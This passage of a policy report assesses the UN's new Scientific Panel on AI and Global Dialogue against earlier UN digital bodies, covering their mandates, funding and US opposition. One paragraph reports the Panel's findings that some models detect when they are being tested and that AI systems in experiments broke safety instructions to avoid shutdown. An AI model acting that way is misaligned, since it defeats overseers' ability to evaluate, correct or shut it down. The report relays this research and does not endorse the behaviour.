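The clearest difference was whether the major powers could accept or use the text. In 2015, the US could cite the norms when it accused others of attacks, while Russia and China could sign up without accepting Western views on self-defence. The cybercrime convention gave Western police a possible way to get evidence from countries outside the Budapest Convention, and gave Russia a UN treaty it could build on. This explanation is somewhat circular, since the best evidence that a text was acceptable is that governments accepted it. It is more convincing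 when we can tell in advance what each side would lose without a deal. The US, for example, lost nothing by leaving the Dubai talks, because the 1988 rules stayed in place.

Voting rules probably mattered too. In the cybersecurity groups, any participant could block a report, so they produced either general norms or nothing. The cybercrime negotiators could fall back on a two-thirds vote, which made it risky for any one country to hold out. But a vote cannot make a state ratify a treaty, and the United States has not joined the one that resulted. None of these talks has yet produced a text that legally binds all three of the United States, China and Russia, and the only new rules they all accepted were voluntary.

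## What have the UN's new AI bodies done so far?

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue have each finished one round of work on schedule. The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva the following week for the first Dialogue. Neither body can make rules, and there is no clear sign yet that either has changed what any government does. They face a harder task in 2027, when governments must try to agree on priorities for AI.

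### What resolution 79/325 asks for

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. Under it, the Secretary-General fills the Panel by holding an open call and recommending 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. He must choose them for their expertise, with a balance of regions and genders, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

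The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the maximum allowed. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Panel summarises existing research and does not do its own. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it may add shorter thematic briefs. Members can report, for example, that a type of safety test often misses dangerous behaviour, but they are not supposed to recommend a law about it. The co-chairs present the report at the Dialogue, and up to twice a year they answer governments' questions in the Assembly. The Panel and the Dialogue must both leave out military AI.

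The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside another UN meeting. The resolution lists seven subjects for it, including safe systems, human rights, gaps in capacity and open-source software. Two ambassadors chair each Dialogue and afterwards write their own summary, which doesn't commit anyone else to its wording.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, in time for the review of the Compact in September 2027. This is the only substantive agreement the resolution calls for. The resolution doesn't specify how detailed the understandings should be or what happens if governments cannot reach any.

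### A report in three months

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and finished their preliminary report about three months later, after a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. The text represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. It covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
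- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

The Panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The companies that build the most advanced models largely design the safety tests for them, and governments mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

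Members call the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act now may be relying on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late.

The Panel's second major theme is concentration. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Having access to these models doesn't mean a country can inspect them or adapt them to its own needs. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

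The report is most useful where it explains what benefits depend on. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved their results on practice problems by 48%, and a version that gave hints and worked step by step improved them by 127%. On a later test of what they had learned, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than students without AI. The tutoring version reduced this harm. A ministry deciding whether to buy chatbots for schools could use that result.

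The Panel's treatment of jobs is less convincing. It cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members take this difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is possible, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so part of the difference may come from which workers the researchers studied.

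### Gaps, slips and a stretched mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledged that it could not say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy, how AI will affect employment overall, or how much AI helps non-state groups to make biological weapons. Although its reports are meant to inform governance, the panel also found little evidence on whether AI governance works. It counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, including laws and voluntary company commitments, but hardly any measure real-world effects.

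The short timetable probably explains some careless errors. To support its claim that synthetic media make authentic content harder to recognise, the Panel cites a paper about whether coding models memorise their training data. For a claim about the benefits of AI in teaching, it cites a 2017 article on a scheme that gave children laptops. The executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the matching passage later uses 1940. These errors don't undermine the main findings. But the Panel has little influence beyond its reputation for rigour, and a government that disliked its conclusions could use the errors to dismiss them.

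Part of the message was not new either. The members cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, for the evidence dilemma and several other central points. The UN adds authors from every region, appointed by the General Assembly, and more attention to matters such as languages and farming. Developing countries may therefore find it harder to dismiss the findings as someone else's agenda, though it's too early to tell.

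In places the members went beyond their non-prescriptive mandate. They call a move from moderating content to regulating the design of persuasive systems "the most urgent governance shift required", which reads as advice. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments and AI developers. They may be right on both points, but sceptical governments will notice that the second is a UN body recommending a role for the UN.

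UN officials were enthusiastic. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, called the realities it describes "independently verified". His description is too strong, because the Panel's members summarised other people's studies and had not yet consulted widely with outside experts. The United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

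### Does the definition of AI hide the people who build it?

The most pointed criticism is of the Panel's definition of AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on the report will leave them out too.

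Salvaggio compares the Panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that someone designs a system's autonomy, and the Panel removed it again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio also objects to the statement that AI learns from "experience", which he thinks makes software sound like a person. He attributes the wording partly to Bengio's concern with AI systems that act in ways their designers don't expect.

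The full report makes clear that companies decide how AI is designed and deployed. Salvaggio himself quotes a sentence that traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". Elsewhere the members write that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

Still, people copy definitions more often than they read whole reports, and the EU's wording shows how closely one text can follow another. A legislator who borrowed the Panel's definition would have to establish responsibility elsewhere in the law. The Panel could easily add in its 2027 report that people design the systems and set their objectives.

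### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Their summary lists more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, besides the 163 national delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other sources give higher totals, such as EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, which reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Turnout was high for a new forum by any of these counts, but convening is not one of the measures this report uses, and Geneva was hosting two other large technology meetings the same week.

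López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw views converging in four areas, as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries have to weigh its risks and build capacity, not just gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
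- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring the different efforts together.

These points are so general that few governments would object to any of them. None includes a sum of money, a deadline or a specific rule.

Governments may agree even less than this suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compares delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The scholars conclude that a human rights approach divides governments.

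It is hard to call human rights an area of convergence when the largest bloc in the room did not mention them. Leaving the phrase out of a short speech is not the same as opposing it, however, so the division may be narrower than it appears. Elsewhere in their summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The scholars thought commitments were most likely on access to AI and the ability to set conditions on it. The difficulty is funding. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement to the meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Participants at a side event described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide.

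CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reports that civil society groups asked for the summary to include "red lines" prohibiting biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas of convergence contains a red line. The limit in the resolution would have put military uses of lethal AI out of scope anyway.

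The Dialogue therefore left all the difficult questions open, including who should pay for capacity, which uses of AI governments should ban, and whether the world needs a stronger institution. It had no power to settle them. The main new idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives instead of replacing them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports this approach, though it notes that such a body could not bind the United States or China. It also compares the idea to the World Health Organization and the UN's civil aviation agency. That comparison is too generous, since both agencies are based on treaties and have their own budgets.

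### The road to New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a yearly UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Panel had begun to publish thematic briefs by mid-November. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue.

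Williams and Cha have less than seven months between their appointment and the Dialogue, though the resolution does not require governments to finish the common understandings by then. The earlier UN talks suggest that a narrow subject would help. One candidate is child protection, which the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles out among the themes of the first summary. Another is Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House describes as countries adopting shared terms, comparable risk categories, and compatible ways of documenting AI systems and reporting incidents.

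Costa Rica's idea looks more promising as a practical step. Governments agree in general that children need protection, but they may disagree once the text becomes specific. Qatar, for example, ratified the cybercrime convention but rejected its articles on child sexual abuse material. Shared definitions of an "incident" or a "high-risk system" would let a regulator in one country use reports from another, and governments could accept the definitions without conceding a principle. The definitions could still cause trouble if companies or governments expect them to become regulation later.

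Readers can judge the result in 2027 by comparing the common understandings with the four areas of convergence from Geneva. If governments only repeat those areas, a year of consultations will have added very little. A shared form for reporting incidents, with a list of countries that intend to use it, would be real progress even without legal force.

### Provisional scores

**It is too early to score either body as a lasting institution.** Neither can pass the ten-year test before August 2035 unless governments make it permanent first. Their legal position is better than that of the Global Alliance for ICT and Development, which depended on a Secretary-General's initiative. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and Chatham House notes that his successor cannot abolish the Dialogue alone but could give it less priority. The Panel's staff come from existing UN offices and donors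 paid for part of its work, so a less interested Secretary-General could weaken it well before any vote.

The score for **binding commitment** is none, by design, and is unlikely to change while the mandates stay as they are. The Panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue only discusses it. Any common understandings reached in 2027 would be a political text. They could later lead to a treaty, but governments would have to negotiate it somewhere else.

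**Neither body can be credited with adding any capacity so far.** The closest thing is the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory of the UN's AI work. Officials launched an expanded version at the Dialogue. A UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, according to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the UN's automatic transcript of the second day. Only 87 involve more than one entity. Tools and research products have about 500 entries each, compared with 152 for training and reporting on results.

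The directory could help a ministry find a course or a fellowship, but it does not create new places. It also comes from a separate group of UN agencies, which governments asked to create it in the 2025 review of the information society summit. To score on capacity, the Panel or the Dialogue would need a result such as a health ministry testing a translation tool because of the report's findings on Tigrinya, and keeping the staff who knew how to test it.

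Uptake, the weaker effect counted separately, is also hard to judge. The Dialogue discussed the Panel's report, but this is weak evidence of uptake because the resolution required the Panel to present it there. Better evidence would be regulators changing their testing requirements and citing the report as a reason, but probably few have done so in the five months since publication.

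## How much do mandate and funding explain?

Mandate and funding explain fairly well which UN digital bodies survived, but not which ones changed anything. The hypothesis is that a body should last and matter if it meets four conditions: member states wrote its mandate, the mandate has no early expiry date, its work feeds into a decision that governments have already scheduled, and it has staff and secure funding. The cases since 2000 offer some support for each condition, but also exceptions to each. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue do well on mandate and timing but badly on funding.

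### Mandates, expiry dates and scheduled decisions

Governments wrote the mandate of the Internet Governance Forum, which is the best evidence in favor of a mandate from member states. By contrast, the Global Alliance for ICT and Development, which the Secretary-General initiated, faded within six years.

The two working groups on enhanced cooperation had mandates from governments, but neither could agree on any recommendations. The cybersecurity groups are a better test of whether the type of mandate matters, because the General Assembly created them all in much the same way. The 2014–2015 group wrote eleven norms and the next one produced no report, so the type of mandate probably doesn't explain the difference. Bodies can also survive without a mandate from the Assembly. The Broadband Commission has lasted since 2010 with the support of two UN agencies, and the schools initiative GeSCI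 lasted as an independent non-profit.

The claim about expiry dates looks wrong. The Forum started as a five-year trial, while the founding announcement of the Global Alliance mentioned no end date. When a body has a deadline, governments must decide whether to renew it, and its supporters have an occasion to organise. A short life can be an advantage for a group with one question to answer. The Working Group on Internet Governance finished in about eight months, and its report led to the Forum, which has lasted longer than any other in this field.

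Governments weakened the deadline for the AI bodies while negotiating resolution 79/325. Under a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" together with the Compact. Under the next draft (United Nations, 2025), the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue them, and the final text kept that wording. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision, though both bodies would probably continue. This protects them from a hostile vote but also makes it easier for them to fade unnoticed, as the Global Alliance did. The Panel has some protection against fading because the Assembly will have to appoint new members when the current terms end in February 2029, but the Dialogue has no equivalent date.

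Two groups from 2004, the Working Group on Internet Governance and the Task Force on Financial Mechanisms, reported in time for the summit's second meeting. That schedule ensured that governments considered both reports, but not that they would fund expensive proposals. Governments adopted the working group's forum, which cost them very little. Closing the gaps in network investment would have cost a great deal, and the task force's report brought in no money.

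A report is less likely to be acted on if it isn't tied to a planned decision. The clearest example is the 2018 High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which proposed three designs that were never used.

The importance of secure funding is hard to test because hardly any of these bodies had it. The ICT Task Force, the Global Alliance and the Forum all depended on voluntary contributions, and only the Forum still operates.

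### The Forum's twenty years on donations

Governments, companies and technical organisations fund the Forum's secretariat through a trust fund run by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF Trust Fund*). The host country separately pays for most of each annual meeting.

Donors paid about $20 million into the Internet Governance Forum's main fund between 2006 and 2025, or roughly $1 million a year, according to the Forum's *Status of Donors' Contributions* (2026). Finland and the European Commission gave more than a quarter of the total. The United States gave $700,000, all of it in 2013 and 2014.

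Contributions to the Forum were erratic, falling from about $949,000 in 2010 to $191,000 in 2011, just after governments had renewed its mandate, and then rising to $1.25 million in 2012. In 2015 and 2016 the secretariat spent about twice what it received, according to BTW Media's *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme*. Most donors pledged for only one year at a time, so the secretariat later set itself a minimum reserve of $1 million, enough for about a year's work.

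The secretariat survived, but it was much smaller than planned. Its planners had budgeted about $2.8 million a year for 2017 to 2025. BTW Media gives figures for five of those years before 2024, and in each the secretariat spent between $0.8 million and $1.2 million. In 2025 it could still support only four working streams between annual meetings, although participants wanted more. This may partly explain why critics found the Forum's results thin, since it takes staff to turn five days of discussion into something regulators can use.

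The Forum's finances have since improved. It received about $2.2 million in 2025 and ended the year with $3.25 million available, well over a year's spending.

Permanence should also bring in some money from the regular budget. When governments adopted the resolution in December 2025, UN officials estimated that carrying out the whole text would cost $1,429,100, as Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) reports. Of this, $1,266,400 would go to the department that hosts the Forum, partly to fund six posts, provided the UN had enough cash.

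Participants at an April 2026 meeting on the Forum's permanent mandate expected the UN's regular budget to provide only "partial" support, with voluntary contributions from donors still covering most of the staffing, premises and activities, according to the Internet Governance Forum (2026). The UN General Assembly had invited the Secretary-General to propose, during its eightieth session, a way to ensure sustainable funding. That session ended in September 2026, and it is unclear whether he made a proposal.

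The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on cross-border legal problems online, argued during the negotiations that any serious discussion of funding the Forum must also cover how to reorganise it. Donors may well want to see reforms before they commit to longer-term funding, but a secretariat that can barely keep up with its existing work will struggle to carry them out.

Voluntary money also comes with conditions. In May 2026 ICANN's board approved a one-time gift of $1 million, more than half of what the secretariat spent in 2025. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* describes the gift as support for the secretariat's operations. According to BTW Media, ICANN wanted an assurance that the money would not go to anything else without its consent, particularly a proposed advocacy role that it considered outside its mission.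 These terms are reasonable for a donor with a limited mission, and ICANN published them, but they show that a large donor can influence which activities go ahead without interfering in the content of any discussion.

### What the AI bodies have to live on

The Panel and the Dialogue received no new money from the regular budget when governments created them. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute as long as the contributions are public. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) concludes that the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and the support that existing UN organisations can spare.

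The promise of "existing resources" is weak because the UN, whose offices are supposed to provide them, plans to cut its budget and staff. In a statement on the UN website, Guterres proposed cutting the 2026 budget by $577 million, or 15%, to $3.238 billion, and staff by 2,681 posts, or almost 19%. He also warned governments of bankruptcy, according to a UN meeting summary. His original proposal, in a UN budget document, had included additional resources for the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

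The digital office grew out of voluntary funding. Its predecessor, the Envoy on Technology's office, received about $5.3 million from donors between January 2021 and November 2024, a third of it from the EU, according to ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). ACABQ is the expert committee that advises the Assembly on the UN budget. Guterres wanted to move six of the Envoy's posts to the regular budget and add ten new ones. The committee supported moving the six but advised against all ten new posts, partly because it wanted a clearer account of how the office would fit in with others working on digital technology. The committee's advice does not bind the Assembly, but it shows how hard it is to add even a few posts.

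The main channel for donations is the Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023. Its donors, which include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, had committed $8.6 million by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That sum also covers digital public infrastructure (such as national identity and payment systems), open-source software and general work on the Compact.

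The fund is now asking for contributions to run the Panel and to help people from developing countries travel to the Dialogue. Its annual report gives no separate sum for either body, so the $8.6 million is an upper limit on what donors had promised the two bodies through the fund by March. The real figure is probably much lower, since most of the commitments date from before the two bodies existed.

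The AI bodies start with funding about as insecure as the Forum's was in 2006. The Forum's record suggests that they could survive this way for a long time, but with too few staff for their tasks and with a few generous donors having a lot of influence. It took the Forum twenty years to get a promise of regular-budget support.

### Why no single office runs the Panel's secretariat

Scarce money also makes UN agencies compete. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes this rivalry in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Several agencies have overlapping mandates on digital technology and AI, and donor money is shrinking. According to Oweke, the agencies fight over responsibilities, lobby governments to negotiate texts that favour them, and interpret rules of procedure to suit themselves.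 He was a negotiator for one side and names no examples, but the incentives he describes are plausible.

The UN has responded to overlap among its agencies mainly by creating groups to coordinate their work. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) lists a 2006 group on the information society with 39 member agencies, a 2015 group on science and technology with 47, and a 2020 group on AI. The committee wanted a full map of these groups before the new digital office also took on a coordinating role.

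This rivalry affected resolution 79/325. According to Oweke, governments did not want the digital office to have sole charge of the Panel's secretariat. The first June 2025 draft mentioned only "UN system-wide capacities", and negotiators then added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, for which ITU and UNESCO provide the secretariat. ITU, UNESCO and the digital office also jointly reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

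Sharing the work gives the Panel access to more expertise and makes it harder for any one agency to steer it. Governments wanted UN staff to handle the logistics and leave the content to the experts, and a single powerful office might have found it difficult to stay out of the content.

The disadvantage is that the Panel may be nobody's main responsibility. If each agency has to cut a fifth of its posts, it will probably protect its own programmes first. The Forum has always had one host department and a small secretariat with its own name, so donors have known whom they were paying and participants have known whom to complain to. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats and experts who met in February 2026 warned against duplication and "mandate drift" in the new AI bodies. Both seem more likely when several agencies share the work and each has its own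 idea of what the Panel is for.

### A faster panel that governments do not own

Governments gave themselves a much larger role in the scientific panels they created on climate change (the IPCC) and biodiversity (IPBES) than they have in the Scientific Panel, as Oweke's comparison shows.

| | IPCC (climate) | IPBES (biodiversity) | Scientific Panel (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments and experts | Governments and experts | The Panel's members, within a broad mandate |
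| Who approves the summary | Governments | Governments | The Panel's members |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |
| Who writes the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | A plenary of all member states | Not specified |

In the climate and biodiversity panels, governments help define what an assessment will cover. Experts then review the evidence and write the report. Governments comment on the drafts and then approve the summary for policymakers, but the experts remain responsible for the scientific conclusions throughout.

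Negotiators also considered a bigger role for governments in the AI panel. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a May 2025 version with a "Plenary on AI" and a 20-member committee to appoint the Panel. Member states would have nominated half of the committee's members for election by the plenary. The June text had fewer details, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and the final resolution includes neither the plenary nor the committee. Developing countries had wanted governments to be able to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

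The Panel works quickly, and published its first report about four months after it first met. A six-year cycle would be too slow for AI, because the Panel's own figures can go out of date within months. The Panel is also independent in that no government can delete a finding it dislikes. Oweke notes that approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. AI could easily become politicised too.

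The Panel gave up governments' commitment to its findings. A government that has helped choose the questions and approved the summary can't easily dismiss the answers when negotiations begin. No government has approved anything in the Panel's report, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself. Another benefit of long cycles is that they leave time for several rounds of review.

For AI, speed and independence were probably the better choice. A summary that governments didn't approve until 2032 would be of little use for regulating the models of 2027. But governments could gain some ownership without a veto. They could, for instance, use the Panel's two yearly sessions with the Assembly to propose questions for the next report, and leave the members free to decide how to answer them. Governments might propose only convenient questions, but the members could add their own.

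The missing rules of procedure are harder to defend. The climate and biodiversity panels have rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing and approving reports, and making decisions. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they settled for what Oweke calls a vague resolution. It requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but gives no procedure for judging them, reviewing drafts or recording disagreements.

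Speakers at the UN Foundation meeting said effective panels have a small writing team with real authority, broad but structured advice from other experts, and a clear process for handling comments. They also recommended stating disagreements openly and explaining the assumptions behind them. A formal outside review usually catches mistakes like the mismatched citations in the Panel's July report.

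The members can presumably write their own rules, since the resolution gives the task to no one else. That would be quick, and it would keep governments out. But a government that disliked a report could then object that it had never agreed to the rules. That objection is predictable, though weaker than a complaint about careless citations.

### What the health panels add

The most systematic recent comparison of expert panels comes from health. In *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn*, Edwards and Goh (2025) looked for lessons for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. They narrowed about 30 panels and similar bodies to 17 and studied six in depth.

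They conclude that a panel's success may depend less on its internal structure than on its position among other institutions. They recommend that a panel be independent but anchored in an intergovernmental process, and that it coordinate with existing bodies to avoid duplicating their work or becoming isolated. They warn against relying on core contributions from UN agencies or on a few donors, and suggest a dedicated trust fund and a review partway through the panel's life.

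The advice on funding closely matches the Forum's history. The Panel has at least part of the recommended position, because the Assembly appoints its members and the Dialogue must receive its report.

The claim about structure is less secure. Five of the six panels had nearly the same arrangement of an executive board, an expert group and a secretariat, so comparing them can't show whether structure matters. Edwards and Goh also left out bodies with temporary mandates of less than two years, so their study can't show whether a short mandate is a handicap. Their paper is more useful as a list of problems that panels run into than as a test of what makes them succeed.

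### What design can and cannot do

Good design can protect a body from some predictable dangers. If the Assembly mandates the body, a new Secretary-General cannot simply drop it. A fixed review date forces governments to decide openly. A few permanent posts keep records and contacts in place when a donor leaves, and published rules make it harder to discredit a report on procedural grounds. None of this is expensive by UN standards: the $1.27 million for the Forum's host department is about 0.04% of the 2026 budget that Guterres proposed.

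A body's design cannot make governments use what it produces. The finance task force had a mandate from the summit, a deadline and a waiting audience, but it still raised no money.

A body's design is also difficult to separate from the support behind it. Governments give permanence and staff posts to bodies they already want, and donors pay for bodies they value. ICANN and the Internet Society had been funding the Forum for almost two decades before it became permanent. If their support kept the Forum going, its mandate explains less of its survival than it seems to. The fall in donations in 2011 also suggests this, because a renewed mandate brought in no money until donors chose to give again.

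A panel therefore seems to need a mandate and funding to survive, but having them doesn't seem to make it influential. Even posts funded from the UN's regular budget depend on governments paying their dues on time, and the UN's cash shortage shows that many do not.

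## How much depends on the United States, China and other powers?

The General Assembly can run an AI body over American objections. In February 2026 it appointed the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. But the United States and China have most of the computing power for advanced AI, and the Assembly is much less able to get anything from them that they don't want to give.

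The hypothesis that great powers decide what happens to UN digital bodies has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a body survives if no major power tries to stop it. The strong form is that a body binds states or builds capacity only if the states that control most of the technology actively support it with votes, money or compliance.

### Testing both forms

| Case | What the major powers did | Bearing on the hypothesis |
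|---|---|---|
| ICT Task Force and Global Alliance | None is known to have tried to stop either one | Against the weak form: the first closed after four years and the second faded |
| GeSCI, the schools initiative | Canada, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland founded it without the US or China | Against the strong form, on a small scale: it trained teachers and officials |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | Governments at the 2003 summit were unwilling to create it | For the strong form: it left little capacity that anyone can confirm |
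| Internet Governance Forum | The US accepted it in 2005, when it posed no threat to American control | For the weak form |
| Dubai telecommunications treaty | The US refused to sign; Russia and China signed | Against the strong form on paper: the treaty binds the states that accepted it |
| Cybersecurity norms | The US, Russia and China all accepted them | Support produced voluntary norms, but apparently not reliable compliance |
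| High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | China was among its donors | Fits the strong form loosely: no government built any of its designs |
| Cybercrime convention | The US and the EU opposed the talks and lost the vote; the EU later signed | Opposition did not stop it, but it binds nobody until 40 states ratify |
| The Compact | Russia led an attempt to stop its adoption | Opposition did not stop it |

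The weak form is wrong as it stands, because the Global Alliance faded without anyone attacking it. The reverse claim, that a major power can stop a UN body by opposing it, is also doubtful. The United States successfully opposed the proposed councils to oversee ICANN in 2005, but those councils required it to hand over a power it already held.

The strong form of the claim has two exceptions, but both are small, and neither required the United States to do anything. GeSCI worked with a limited number of schools, and the Dubai treaty has probably changed little for the operators it covers.

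Judging by these cases, a UN body can study, discuss and train without a great power's help, but it cannot change how that power or its companies behave unless the power cooperates. Even formal support may not be enough, as the cybersecurity norms suggest.

### How the United States turned against the AI bodies

In August 2025 the US joined the consensus on AI resolution 79/325, although it was willing to force a vote that day. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the US demanded a vote at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The US may have seen little reason to fight the AI resolution because it gave neither body power over governments or new money from the regular budget.

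In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the US to leave 66 international organisations and stop funding them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 UN entities among them. One is the department that hosts the Internet Governance Forum. The list published by GovInfo (2026) also includes two digital bodies outside the UN: the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments work together on human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries strengthen their cybersecurity.

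JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the White House as objecting that many of the 66 promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". The most important scientific body on the list is probably the IPCC, the climate panel.

Governments help set the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, but the US still left. So giving governments a larger role in the Scientific Panel on AI would probably not win over this administration.

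The Assembly voted on the Panel's members the next month, at American request. Paraguay joined the US in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member. In all, 121 of the Assembly's 193 members voted or abstained. The other 72 recorded no position, and some of them may have been absent. The US was still largely isolated, since its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

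The American delegate called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Newsday (2026) also reports that the US would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

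The worry about ceding authority does not fit the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the Assembly received a single list of 40 names to accept or reject. Britain, which supports the Panel, raised a related concern at the same meeting. Its delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Doing so would take almost no effort and would answer a reasonable criticism, though it would not satisfy a government that thinks the UN should stay out of the subject.

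In June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau went further and spoke of dispelling the "myth of AI global governance" in organisations such as the UN, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was addressing a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths.

Many governments appear to want both the American partnership and the UN bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten new partners joined Pax Silica at that summit, including the EU, Germany, Costa Rica and El Salvador. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations on the UN's AI resolution, and El Salvador was about to co-chair the first Global Dialogue.

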